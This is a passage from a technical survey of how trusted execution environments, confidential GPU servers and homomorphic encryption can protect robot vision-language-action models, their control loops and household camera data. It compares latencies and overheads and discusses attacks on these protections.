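A camera that records 30 images a second takes about 32 images while TEE-X processes one. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.6 metres in that time. Compressing the model further barely helps. At 1.75 MB, inference still took 0.96 s and accuracy fell to 94.6%.

Using more cores could help. If the work divided perfectly among all eight cores of the Xavier, one image would take 135 ms, or about seven images a second. Thor has 14 cores, and each would have to be 2.3 times as fast as a Xavier core to reach 30 images a second. Even then, the robot would have no processor time left for anything else. Thor's cores are newer and may be that fast, but TEE-X has no results for them.

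At present, this approach suits tasks that can tolerate a one-second delay, such as checking whether a face belongs to the owner before the robot unlocks a door. It is too slow for avoiding obstacles or guiding the robot's hand.

### Protecting only some of the layers

A developer can avoid much of the delay by keeping part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on unprotected hardware. An early example is DarkneTZ, which Mo and colleagues tested on a phone-like board with 16 MB of secure memory. They ran the first layers outside the TEE and the last layers inside it. The model's maker encrypts the protected layers, and only the trusted application has the key.

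Mo and colleagues hid layers of a model in a trusted execution environment to stop membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The last layers reveal the most about which records were used. With only the output layer hidden, the attacker did no better than guessing, and processor time for inference rose by about 3%. Hiding as many layers as would fit raised it by up to ten times. The researchers attribute most of this increase to starting the trusted application and reserving its memory, which a robot could do once when it is switched on.

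DarkneTZ leaves the input image and the first layers exposed, so an intruder on a household robot could still watch the living room. The intruder could also copy the first layers, which learn general features such as colours and are the easiest part of a network to reuse for other tasks. DarkneTZ would protect the people whose homes appear in the training data, but not the family using the robot. A developer could put the first layers in the TEE instead, but the intermediate results that leave it can still reveal a good deal about the image.

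Other designs divide the work within each layer, often by masking the input. The TEE adds random numbers r to the input x and sends the sum to the GPU, which computes (x + r)W = xW + rW. The TEE then subtracts rW, which it computed in advance, to get xW. The GPU never receives x itself, but it needs W, so the weights are exposed unless the developer disguises them too.

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) combined masking with an Intel TEE that holds the parts of a language model they considered most sensitive, including much of the attention mechanism. The model produced a token every 118 ms, compared with 57 ms on the GPU alone and 554 ms entirely inside the TEE. If π0.5 slowed by the same factor of 2.06, a run would take 200 ms instead of 97 ms, and the extra 103 ms would fit within the 380 ms that action chunks leave free.

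That estimate is optimistic. Nayan and colleagues used a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card and a language model cut down to four layers. A speed of 57 ms per token is slow for such a small model on that card, so the overhead would probably be more than a factor of two relative to optimised code. Their security results don't show how much protection the split itself provides, because the defence they tested against imitation also altered the model's outputs.

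On the Xavier, splitting the model saved no time compared with TEE-X. Wilson and colleagues measured 1.79 s for methods that divide a model by layers, 1.46 s for those that divide it by operations, and 1.08 s for their compressed model. Every transfer between the worlds takes time, and masking takes more. Moon and colleagues found the same when they simulated ShadowNet, which disguises the weights of the layers it sends to the accelerator. ShadowNet took 4.3 times as long as their own system with the disguise and 1.4 times as long without it.

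Splitting makes more sense if most of the model is already public. Many developers start from a published model and train adapters, small sets of additional weights, on private data. Keeping all the adapters in a TEE causes excessive delay because of the constant communication, according to *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract reports that protecting only the most sensitive adapters reduced latency by a factor of two to three and TEE memory by a factor of four. An attacker's imitation was no more accurate than when the TEE held everything. A robot maker that builds on a published VLA would give competitors nothing new by exposing the public part, but the owner's images would still be exposed.

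### Moving the accelerator to the protected side

ASGARD, by Moon and colleagues, protects the whole model and still uses the accelerator. It relies on a small trusted hypervisor beneath Linux, rather than TrustZone, to create a protected virtual machine for the model. Before inference, the hypervisor gives that machine control of the NPU and sets the chip's memory controls so that Linux can't read the memory the NPU is using. It resets the NPU before Linux can use it again, so that no weights remain inside. Because the virtual machine runs its own cut-down Linux, the manufacturer's NPU driver works without changes.

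On the Rockchip chip, this added 2% to the running time of MobileNetV1. Handing over the NPU took less than 0.04 ms each way. Across six small networks, the overhead ranged from about −1% to 6% after the researchers reduced how often the virtual machine had to hand control back to Linux. For one of those networks, a small text decoder, the virtual machine originally had to do this 38 times per run because the NPU couldn't perform some of the decoder's operations, and the overhead was 34%. Grouping those operations cut the number to 20 and the overhead to 3%.

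MobileNetV1 and InceptionV3 both finish well within 33 ms under ASGARD, so a robot with such a chip could classify every camera image inside a TEE. This is the strongest evidence that a TEE doesn't have to be slow, and that the delay in TEE-X comes mostly from not using an accelerator.

To run ASGARD on a Jetson, a developer would have to write new hypervisor code to control memory access and reset for the Jetson's GPU, which is more complicated than the Rockchip NPU. The test networks were also tiny compared with a VLA. ASGARD stops intruders who control Linux, but unlike a hardware TEE, it doesn't stop someone who opens the robot and reads its memory chips.

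### The camera image remains exposed

ASGARD and TEE-X were both built to protect the maker's model. In both, a normal-world program puts the input image into shared memory before inference starts, so an intruder who controls Linux can copy every image even though the whole network runs in the TEE. TEE-X also loads the weights through ordinary memory, so a maker would have to encrypt them for that step, as DarkneTZ does.

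Mo and colleagues note that TrustZone can take control of cameras and microphones on certain internal connections, which would keep Linux from reading the owner's images. But the programs that build the map, avoid obstacles and run the VLA also need those images. The developer would have to either move those programs into the TEE, where they would have no GPU on a Jetson, or give the robot a separate camera for the protected task.

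## Can a trusted execution environment keep control deadlines and withstand physical access?

Control code suits a trusted execution environment (TEE) better than a vision model does because it is small. A basic motor controller is about a dozen lines of arithmetic. Helix 02's 10-million-parameter balance network would need 20 MB with 16-bit weights, a quarter of Jetson Thor's default secure memory. Running it 1,000 times a second would still require about 10 billion multiplications a second.

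A TEE can meet control deadlines if the developer limits how long the secure code runs and keeps Linux from scheduling it. The TEE offers weaker protection against someone who can open the robot.

### A safety check on a car's brakes

Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, left the controller in the normal world and put a check on it in TrustZone's secure world. The secure code reads the sensors first and keeps its own copy of the controller's settings. After the controller has computed its command, the secure code checks that it met the deadline and that the controlled quantity is within the limits

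setpoint ± e^(−ωξt)

where the setpoint is the target value, t is time, and ω and ξ describe how quickly and smoothly the system should settle. The limits start wide and close in on the target. If the quantity crosses them, the secure code starts a recovery, such as switching to a backup controller.

The researchers tested this on a simulated anti-lock braking system, which controls how much a wheel skids. Slowing from 35 to 5 m/s normally took 62.9 metres. An attack that changed the target amount of skidding added 27.8 metres, but only 1 metre with CyFence, which detected the attack after 0.18 seconds and switched controllers. The slowest detection took 0.88 seconds, but that attack added only 0.76 metres even without CyFence.

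Such a braking loop typically runs 200 times a second, or once every 5 ms. On a microcontroller with TrustZone, the two switches between worlds took 8 and 4 microseconds (µs). The check took 490 µs with a standard mathematics library and 15 µs with a table of precomputed values, for totals of 502 and 27 µs.

The table version takes 0.5% of the period, which Longari and colleagues fairly call negligible. They say the same of the library version, but it takes 10% of the period and would take half of each cycle in a robot's 1 ms balance loop. A motor drive running 100,000 times a second has 10 µs per cycle, which is less than the two switches alone take.

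CyFence protects integrity much more than privacy. The controller still receives its sensor readings in the normal world, where an intruder can read them. The formula for the limits also assumes a linear controller, but a neural network that keeps a robot balanced is nonlinear. Longari and colleagues suggest that complex machines such as cooperative robots respond to an attack by shutting down, but a humanoid that shuts down while walking could fall on someone.

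### The cost of entering the secure world

Switching takes longer on a computer that runs Linux. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) timed calls on a Raspberry Pi 3 to OP-TEE, the secure operating system that Jetson boards also use. Connecting, opening a session, sending one command and closing everything took about 20 ms, including 18 ms to open the session. Sending a command in an already open session took 280 µs.

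If a robot opens the session at startup, each control cycle adds only the 280 µs overhead. That is 5.6% of a 5 ms cycle but 28% of a 1 ms cycle. Thor's newer processor should be faster, although calls on Thor also pass through a hypervisor.

The secure code can also delay other work. Babar and Hasan note that OP-TEE doesn't let a more urgent task interrupt a neural network running in the secure world. A developer can shorten the wait by sending the network in one layer at a time, but this adds switches between the secure and normal worlds. In one of their examples, three networks needed 69% of a processor's time for computation. Adding 20 time units of switching per layer raised this to 105%, so the processor could no longer run all three on time.

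DeepTrustRT groups as many layers as fit in secure memory, including layers from different networks, and sends them in together. In the example, this cut the load to 79%. *Optimizing Confidential Deep Learning for Real-Time Systems* (Babar, 2025) reports that grouping allowed up to three times as many sets of tasks to meet their deadlines under one common scheduling method and up to five times as many under another. Grouping also reduced switches by a factor of up to 11.

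Much of this gain comes from opening fewer sessions. A robot that kept one session open would already avoid most of the 20 ms per layer, so grouping would help it less. Larger groups also make urgent tasks wait longer. If the robot has several processor cores, its developer can avoid this delay for motor control by giving it its own core.

### Lost clock ticks

Secure code on a microcontroller often blocks the normal world's interrupts while it works, so that malware can't interfere halfway through. Unfortunately, many real-time operating systems keep time by counting regular timer interrupts, called ticks. The hardware can hold only one missed tick until the secure code finishes, and any others disappear. If ticks are T seconds apart and the secure code starts φ seconds after a tick and runs for A seconds, the number lost is

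max(0, ⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1)

*Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with ticks 0.1 ms apart. Checking 256 KB of software for attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a report of the running software for a remote party, put the clock 0.2 seconds behind. Installing a 128 KB update put it 2.9 seconds behind.

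The next tests used two motor controllers that ran every 20 ms. In the speed controller, secure code ran 100 times a second, and the controller's clock lost one tick each time. The average speed error rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second, against a target speed of around 100. In the position controller, a single 19 ms block at the wrong moment caused a missed update and a position error of up to 3.2 degrees. In a 70 cm robot arm with a directly driven shoulder, that error would move the hand by about 4 cm. The software reported no error in either case because the controller was on time by its own clock.

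Joia Neto and colleagues solved the timekeeping problem by having the secure world count the ticks and update the operating system's records before returning control. This took about 120 processor cycles per tick on FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time system. But a motor controller still gets no processor time during a 2.9-second update, so a robot should install updates only while parked.

Another option is to let the operating system interrupt the protected task. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) does this for code whose correct execution must be proved to a remote party. The secure world monitors each interruption and exposes any tampering with the task's data, timing or order of instructions.

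### When Linux withholds processor time

A trusted application runs only when the normal world calls it, so an intruder who controls Linux can stop a controller in the secure world by never calling it, or delay it by slowing the processor.

RT-TEE, a design from 2022, addresses this with a secure timer that takes the processor back from Linux and a clock that Linux can't change. One scheduler divides processor time between the two worlds, and Linux schedules its own programs within its share. In *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested RT-TEE on a simulated drone by halving the processor's speed while the drone was working out its position. With OP-TEE, the position error exceeded 3 metres in places, enough for the drone to crash into machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change, and the error stayed small.

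*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) applied the same idea to a real drone. A Raspberry Pi 4 planned the drone's path, while a separate autopilot board kept it stable. The planner ran in a protected environment with direct access to the laser distance sensor and the autopilot. It used Linux for networking, but placed its requests in a shared queue and carried on without waiting for an answer.

When the planner ran as a normal Linux program, killing it made the drone fail its obstacle-avoidance test. With Ringmaster, the drone still avoided the obstacle after the researchers crashed Linux. This protection slowed bulk data transfers by 0 to 3%. Single requests to Linux slowed more. The average file read took 3.0 µs instead of 1.6 µs, and the slowest took 585 µs instead of 84 µs. Those delays don't affect obstacle avoidance, which doesn't depend on Linux.

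This arrangement also has a privacy benefit that CyFence lacks. Because the protected side owns the distance sensor, an intruder in Linux can't read it directly. The test provides less evidence about fast motor control, which the separate autopilot handled. *FC-TEE* reports an average execution overhead of 2.7% on a real drone for a lighter design that protects only selected flight-control tasks, isolating their memory from the other tasks.

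### Average and worst-case delays on Intel processors

The external computer that commands a robot such as the Franka arm may have an Intel processor. Intel offers two TEEs: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. In *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025) measured how late a program woke up after setting a timer, using hour-long tests on a server with real-time Linux. WAMR and Gramine are two software layers for running programs inside SGX.

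| Set-up | Average delay, idle | Longest delay, idle | Longest delay, busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 5 µs | 0.018 ms | 0.028 ms |
| SGX with WAMR | 17 µs | 1.7 ms | 3.7 ms |
| SGX with Gramine | 62 µs | 4.4 ms | 64 ms |
| Virtual machine, no TEE | 26 µs | 990 ms | 1,365 ms |
| Virtual machine with TDX | 137 µs | 50 ms | 999 ms |

All the averages would fit in a 1 ms cycle, but none of the protected set-ups would meet the deadline every time. The Franka arm stops after 20 ms of lost commands, so it could keep running despite the delays with WAMR, but the longest delays with Gramine or TDX would stop it. The unprotected virtual machine had even longer delays than the longest ones in the last row, so TDX isn't their main cause.

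Heavy memory use caused even longer delays, reaching 18.6 minutes with WAMR, compared with a maximum of 7.8 ms without a TEE. Yuhala and colleagues conclude that strict real-time guarantees are theoretically impossible with SGX or TDX, because the host's operating system can always withhold processor time. They assume the host is run by a cloud operator whose contracts discourage this, which doesn't cover an intruder who wants the robot to fail.

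### An attacker with the robot in hand

The owner of a robot can open it and work on it for months without anyone noticing. A thief, a repair shop or a second-hand buyer has similar access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks on TEEs require someone to install a device on the machine, which is harder to do to a server in a guarded data centre.

TrustZone controls which programs can read a block of memory but doesn't itself encrypt the contents, although some chips add encryption. *YAVIN* (2026) explains that data sent from the processor to the memory chips is exposed to anyone who can physically reach the connection. Server TEEs such as SGX and TDX encrypt memory to prevent this.

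In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from server TEEs despite their memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* traces both to the same weakness: identical data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so the encryption leaks patterns. Correcting this requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a robot sold with such a chip would keep the weakness for as long as it is in service.

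These attacks targeted server processors and don't show that the same methods would work on a Jetson. Jetson boards also have soldered memory, which makes it harder to insert a device. Still, since encrypted memory in expensive servers can fail against an attacker with physical access, a robot maker shouldn't assume that a cheaper chip in a customer's home will be more secure.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from an AMD server processor using software alone. The processor derives its attestation key from this secret, so anyone with the secret could presumably forge a report that a machine is genuine and up to date.

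Side channels, such as a computation's timing or power use, are another risk. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, explain that TEEs built into a processor share hardware with untrusted code, which makes switching between them fast but gives attackers more to exploit. Any program on the same chip can use some side channels, but measuring power use generally requires access to the device. A robot could be an easy target for such measurements because its control loops repeat the same computation up to 1,000 times a second. Habeeb and Chen exclude side channels and physical attacks from Ringmaster's guarantees.

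A competitor could buy one robot, extract the maker's model weights and never need to attack another, because robots of the same type usually carry the same model. Giving each robot its own decryption key wouldn't prevent this, because the decrypted weights would still be identical. A family is less exposed than the maker, since an attacker would need their particular robot to get the images and maps stored on it. They should erase these before selling the robot or sending it for repair.

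### What a separate security chip adds

In June 2026, the chip maker Infineon announced that it had integrated its OPTIGA TPM with Jetson Thor (*Infineon Advances Post-Quantum Security for Robotics Applications*, press release in The Quantum Insider). A TPM (trusted platform module) is a security chip, separate from the main processor, that stores keys and signs reports.

The chip supports measured boot, in which each piece of startup software takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before running it and stores the fingerprint in the chip. The chip can sign this record, so the maker can check remotely whether the robot started with approved software. The maker can also set the chip to release the key to the model's weights only if the fingerprints are correct. A thief who replaces the robot's software then can't simply get the key from the chip.

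A separate chip shares no processor hardware with untrusted code, but Abela and colleagues note that this extra trust makes it less efficient. It suits occasional jobs, such as unlocking a key at start-up, better than work in every control cycle. TEEs in deployed robots and vehicles now appear to do similar jobs. Habeeb and Chen observe that their main uses are secure boot and cryptography.

The chip doesn't hide data during computation. Once it releases the key, Thor's processor and GPU work on decrypted weights and readable camera images in their own memory. Measured boot can also miss later intrusions. Longari and colleagues point out that secure boot can't stop an attacker from exploiting a memory error in approved software while it is running. If an intruder got into a robot this way over Bluetooth, the start-up record would still list only approved software.

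## Can the large model run on a confidential remote server instead?

A robot can keep its fast control loops on board and send camera images to a remote server that runs the large model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs support TEEs, but Jetson Thor's GPU doesn't appear to. With well-configured software, the TEE typically slows a language model by a few per cent. The network usually adds more delay, and the connection can fail.

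Only the slow layers of the robot's control system can run on a remote server. A 10 ms round trip takes as long as ten cycles of a humanoid's balance loop, so balance, joint control and emergency stops have to stay on the robot.

A remote server makes most sense for models that are too large for the robot's own computer. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates running times from each chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. For π0, the 2.7-billion-parameter predecessor of π0.5, the estimate is 53 ms on Jetson Thor and 3 ms on a B100 data-centre GPU, so a robot can run π0 on board. A hypothetical version with 16.7 billion parameters would take about 480 ms on Thor and 25 ms on the B100. One with 81 billion wouldn't fit on Thor but would take 104 ms on the B100. These estimates are optimistic, since real code on a desktop GPU took 21 to 36% longer than estimated.

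The maker also has reason to prefer a server because, if the weights never leave the data centre, a competitor can't extract them by buying a robot and taking it apart.

### From the camera to the GPU and back

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), describe a prototype for private conversations with a language model on an H100 GPU. The GPU works with an AMD processor whose TEE protects a whole virtual machine. For a robot, the same protocol would work like this:

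1. **Key exchange.** The robot generates a fresh pair of keys and exchanges public keys with the virtual machine. Each side then computes the same shared secret, which never crosses the network.
2. **Attestation.** The robot requests signed reports from the server's processor and GPU. It checks that both are genuine and in protected mode, and that the fingerprint of the virtual machine's software matches a published value. If a check fails, the robot sends no images.
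3. **Request.** The robot encrypts its images, joint positions and instruction, and numbers the message so that an attacker can't send an old one again.
4. **Decryption.** The virtual machine decrypts the request in its protected memory, prepares the images and encrypts them again for the GPU. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the GPU can read. The GPU copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there.
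5. **Inference.** The GPU runs the model on readable numbers.
6. **Reply.** The action chunk returns through the virtual machine, which encrypts it for the robot.

The attestation report must be tied to the keys from the first step. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from one machine while reading the robot's messages on another.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how the GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU combines that key with fingerprints of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign the report. A program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference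 values.

The maker can protect its weights in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a model's owner can withhold the decryption key until the virtual machine passes attestation.

The table shows where encryption applies on two generations of GPU, Hopper (such as the H100) and Blackwell (such as the B200).

| Location of the data | Hopper | Blackwell |
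|---|---|---|
| The server's main memory, within the virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, but closed to outside access | Sources differ |

The entries for the links come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell adds encryption of GPU memory, but they couldn't test it. NVIDIA's description of Blackwell's multi-GPU mode mentions new encryption only for the links between GPUs. A VLA that fits on one GPU doesn't use those links, so Hopper's lack of encryption on them wouldn't affect it.

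### What protected mode costs

The measured overhead ranges from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on the same server with Intel processors. Chrapek and colleagues rented H100s from Microsoft Azure.

| Source | GPU | Model | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
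| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 28.5% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 8 billion, 4 to 16 requests at once | About 4.6% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32 billion, average over batch sizes | 0.3% fewer requests a second |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.4 to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
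| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, adapted software | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% in the worst case |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1 to 7.5% lower throughput |

NVIDIA sells these GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. Their best results are still plausible because the university researchers also measured small overheads on Hopper.

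Most of the single-GPU overhead comes from launching kernels, the small programs that the CPU starts one after another on the GPU to run a model. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 3.5 microseconds (µs) without protection and 15.7 µs with it, because the protected command travels through an encrypted channel. The arithmetic ran at almost normal speed. As a model grows, each kernel has more arithmetic to do, so the extra 12 µs becomes a smaller share of the running time.

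Developers can avoid most of this overhead by recording the whole series as a CUDA graph, which the processor launches with a single command. In a test program with about 181 launches per step, protection raised the time from 2.64 to 6.36 ms without a graph, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 ms with one. The increase without a graph is about 20 µs per launch, so 12 µs is a low estimate for real programs.

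These tests all used language models, so the overhead for a VLA has to be estimated. At 2.7 billion parameters, π0 is closest in size to the model that slowed by 28.5%. Its image input helps keep the overhead down, because three cameras supply 768 of its roughly 800 input tokens and the GPU processes them together in large kernels. Generating actions is likely to add more overhead, because π0 refines each chunk in ten small passes, one after another, and each needs its own kernel launches. If a call launched 2,000 kernels separately, protection would add 24 ms at 12 µs per launch, or 40 ms at 20 µs. That is many times the 3 ms of computing estimated for a B100. However, the added time matters more to a robot than the percentage slowdown, and it is only 2 to 4% of a one-second action chunk.

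Encrypting the images for the GPU takes little time. Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels total 0.45 MB and take about 0.1 ms to encrypt at the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured. Even a pair of full-resolution images from NEO's cameras, about 53 MB uncompressed, would take less than 6 ms.

Loading a model onto the GPU is much slower with protection. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to GPU at 3.5 GB a second with protection and 51.6 GB a second without, so 8 GB of weights would take 2.3 seconds to load instead of 0.16. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that kept switching between three language models and found 45 to 70% higher throughput without protection. A robot's server should therefore keep the VLA loaded.

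A server could also run the model on a CPU with a TEE. Chrapek and colleagues found that running Llama 2 in a TEE on Intel CPUs lowered throughput by less than 10% and raised latency by less than 20%. For short inputs and few simultaneous requests, renting a protected GPU cost up to twice as much as a protected CPU for the same output. CPUs stopped being cheaper as inputs grew, and GPUs were much faster in all cases, so a GPU is the better choice for a VLA that has hundreds of image tokens and a deadline.

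### Fitting the round trip into an action chunk

The network delay depends on the connection and the distance to the server. The table combines assumptions from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* with its estimates for π0 on an unprotected B100. The last column gives the totals in control steps of 20 ms, as converted in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026).

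| Where the model runs | Network round trip | Total delay | Full control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board (Jetson Thor) | None | 53 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 5 ms | 8 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server, 5G | 20 ms | 28 ms | 1 |
| Nearby server, 4G | 50 ms | 73 ms | 3 |
| Nearby cloud, wired | 20 ms | 23 ms | 1 |
| Distant cloud, 4G | 250 ms | 273 ms | 13 |

The round-trip times are assumptions rather than measurements, and real networks can be slower. The local network in Black and colleagues' experiments added 10 to 20 ms. The mobile totals also imply that the robot sends less than 50 KB per request, about a tenth of the size of three uncompressed images. Sending those images would take about 45 ms over 5G and 190 ms over 4G at the paper's assumed upload speeds.

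Splitting the model between robot and server doesn't help much. If the server processed the images and the robot generated the actions, the robot would have to download the model's intermediate results. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that this download alone would take 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G.

Now take a robot that uses chunks of 50 actions at 50 Hz, so that each chunk covers one second. It requests a new chunk after every 25 steps, when 500 ms of the current plan remain. The reply has to arrive within that time:

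network round trip + protected inference < 500 ms

Suppose the round trip takes 100 ms and unprotected inference takes 97 ms, as it did for π0.5 in the same experiments. In the worst single-GPU case above, throughput fell by 39%, so each call took about 64% longer. The same slowdown would raise inference time from 97 ms to about 160 ms, for a total of about 260 ms, or 13 control steps.

| Event | Delay before the new chunk arrives | Old plan left at that point |
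|---|---|---|
| Normal request | 260 ms | 240 ms |
| One lost packet, resent after 200 ms | 460 ms | 40 ms |
| Two losses in a row | 660 ms | None for the last 160 ms |
| Connection lost | No new chunk | Plan ends 500 ms after the request |

The robot can tolerate one lost packet, but it reacts more slowly. With the normal delay, it can take up to 760 ms to respond to something new, and at 1.5 m/s it travels 1.1 metres in that time. One lost packet raises this to 960 ms and 1.4 metres. After a loss, the robot could send a fresh image instead of resending the old one, so that the new chunk at least reflects the current scene.

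When the connection drops, the robot has between 240 and 740 ms of planned movement left, depending on how recently a chunk arrived. A program on the robot must then bring it to a safe stop. An arm above a table can simply freeze, but a humanoid in mid-step has to finish the step and regain its balance.

Reconnecting can take longer than the chunk lasts. Biderman and colleagues measured 2 to 6 seconds for attestation at the start of each session. A robot should complete attestation before it starts moving, and could keep a second session open with a backup server. If the same virtual machine is still running after a short interruption, both sides can continue with their existing keys.

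A small local model could take over for a while if the connection drops. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) alternates calls to a remote VLA with predictions from a 7.4-million-parameter network, which takes 21 ms on a small Jetson board. In simulation, this roughly halved the number of remote calls and raised the success rate by 11 and 15.5 percentage points on two tasks, compared with π0.5 alone. The paper tested planned alternation, not a lost connection, and errors could build up if the small network had to continue alone.

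Old images can make the robot fail even when every chunk arrives on time. Agouzoul simulated an arm controlled by SmolVLA, a small open VLA. A delay of 20 steps, or 400 ms, cut success from about 61% to between 10 and 12% with no correction for the delay, and from 75% to 20% with real-time chunking. Black and colleagues' robots coped much better with added delay, but Agouzoul's arm executed all 50 actions of each chunk, and real-time chunking requires the robot to replan before the chunk ends. A robot that replans every 25 steps should do better than Agouzoul's results suggest.

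The most reliable method in that test added a small network that adjusts each action using the latest camera image. Its success rate stayed in the mid-to-high 60s in percentage terms at delays of up to 15 steps, and was about 58% at 20. That network has 32 million parameters, so it could run on the robot while the VLA runs remotely.

Rare long delays are harder to plan for because the GPU benchmarks report only averages and medians. Yuhala and colleagues found that a virtual machine can occasionally stall for far longer. Chrapek and colleagues excluded about 0.64% of their Intel TEE samples from their latency plots as outliers, where each sample was the time a language model took to generate one word on a CPU. If VLA requests stalled as often, a robot making two requests a second would encounter a stall about every 78 seconds. A robot maker would need to measure the slowest requests over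 many hours before relying on the 240 ms margin.

### Who can still learn something

The family has to trust the companies that make the server's processor and GPU. Gu and colleagues note that much of NVIDIA's design is secret, so outsiders can't easily check it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the cloud operator must guarantee that the hardware's signing key hasn't leaked and that the attestation measurements are correct. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration also required trusting Azure, because its virtual machines ran closed-source code. Physical attacks on server TEEs also remain possible.

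Attestation identifies the server's software, but it doesn't show that the software protects privacy. A TEE will run the maker's program even if that program saves every image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting data owners audit what happens to their data. A family can't do this alone, so an independent auditor would have to inspect the program and publish its fingerprint. The maker also controls the robot's software, and therefore whether the robot checks that fingerprint. Without such an audit, the arrangement protects the family from the cloud operator but not from the maker.

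The operator can still cut the robot off, since these TEEs don't guarantee that a service stays available. The operator can also observe some activity on the server. Gu and colleagues found that, on an H100, parts of the commands between processor and GPU remained readable, and that the duration of some memory transfers could reveal their size. They reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed parts and hiding the timing differences.

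Anyone who can watch the network connection can also see when the robot sends messages and how large they are. If it calls the VLA only while doing chores, the traffic shows when it is working and may reveal the household's routine. Message sizes can also hint at what the camera sees, because a compressed image of a bare wall is smaller than one of a cluttered room. The robot could hide both by sending messages of equal size at a constant rate, even when idle. At 50 KB twice a second, that would use about 8.6 GB of data a day.

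## How slow is a neural network under fully homomorphic encryption?

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server never decrypts the robot's images, so the family doesn't have to trust the makers of the server's chips as it would with a TEE. But FHE is slow. The fastest measured system takes about 0.3 seconds to classify one 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail on eight data-centre GPUs. Finding objects in a larger image took 17.5 hours on one processor thread.

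### A dot product and a ReLU

FHE hides a number under a large random mask that only the key can remove, and adds a little noise. Without the noise, an attacker who collected enough encrypted numbers could work out the key with basic algebra.

In a toy version, the robot's key is 123. To encrypt the pixel value 3, the robot multiplies it by 100, picks the random number 41, and computes 41 × 123 + 300 + 2 = 5,345, where the 2 is noise. It sends the server the pair (41, 5,345). To encrypt the pixel value 5, it picks 68 and a noise of −1, and sends (68, 8,863).

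Suppose a neuron on the server has the weights 3 and −2. The server multiplies each pair by its weight and adds the results:

3 × (41, 5,345) − 2 × (68, 8,863) = (−13, −1,691)

The robot removes the mask by computing −1,691 + 13 × 123 = −92, divides by 100, and rounds to −1. This is correct, since 3 × 3 − 2 × 5 = −1. The server computed the dot product with a few ordinary multiplications and additions. The noise grew from 2 to 8, and if it passed 50, the robot would round to the wrong number.

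Many networks next apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. On ordinary numbers this takes one comparison, but the server can't see whether its result is negative. It can only add and multiply, so it has to replace the ReLU with a polynomial. Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a polynomial of degree 4 in *Peregrine*, which multiplies out to roughly

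0.1496 + 0.5x + 0.2992x² − 0.01662x⁴

At x = −1 this gives −0.07 instead of 0, and at x = 2 it gives 2.08 instead of 2. Both are close enough for a network retrained to use the approximation. At x = 5 it gives −0.26 instead of 5, so Ling and colleagues scale the inputs to stay between −3 and 3. Unusual lighting could still push a robot's network outside the range it was trained for. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running FHE on several GPUs, lists robustness to unfamiliar inputs as an open problem.

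The polynomial is slow to compute because it multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. In the toy version, both factors are scaled by 100, so their product is scaled by 10,000, and the server has to divide by 100 to restore the original scale. In a real scheme, numbers wrap around at an upper limit called the modulus, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, and each of these divisions shrinks the modulus. Multiplying by a fractional weight such as 0.37 also requires a division. The level is the number of divisions left before the modulus is too small.

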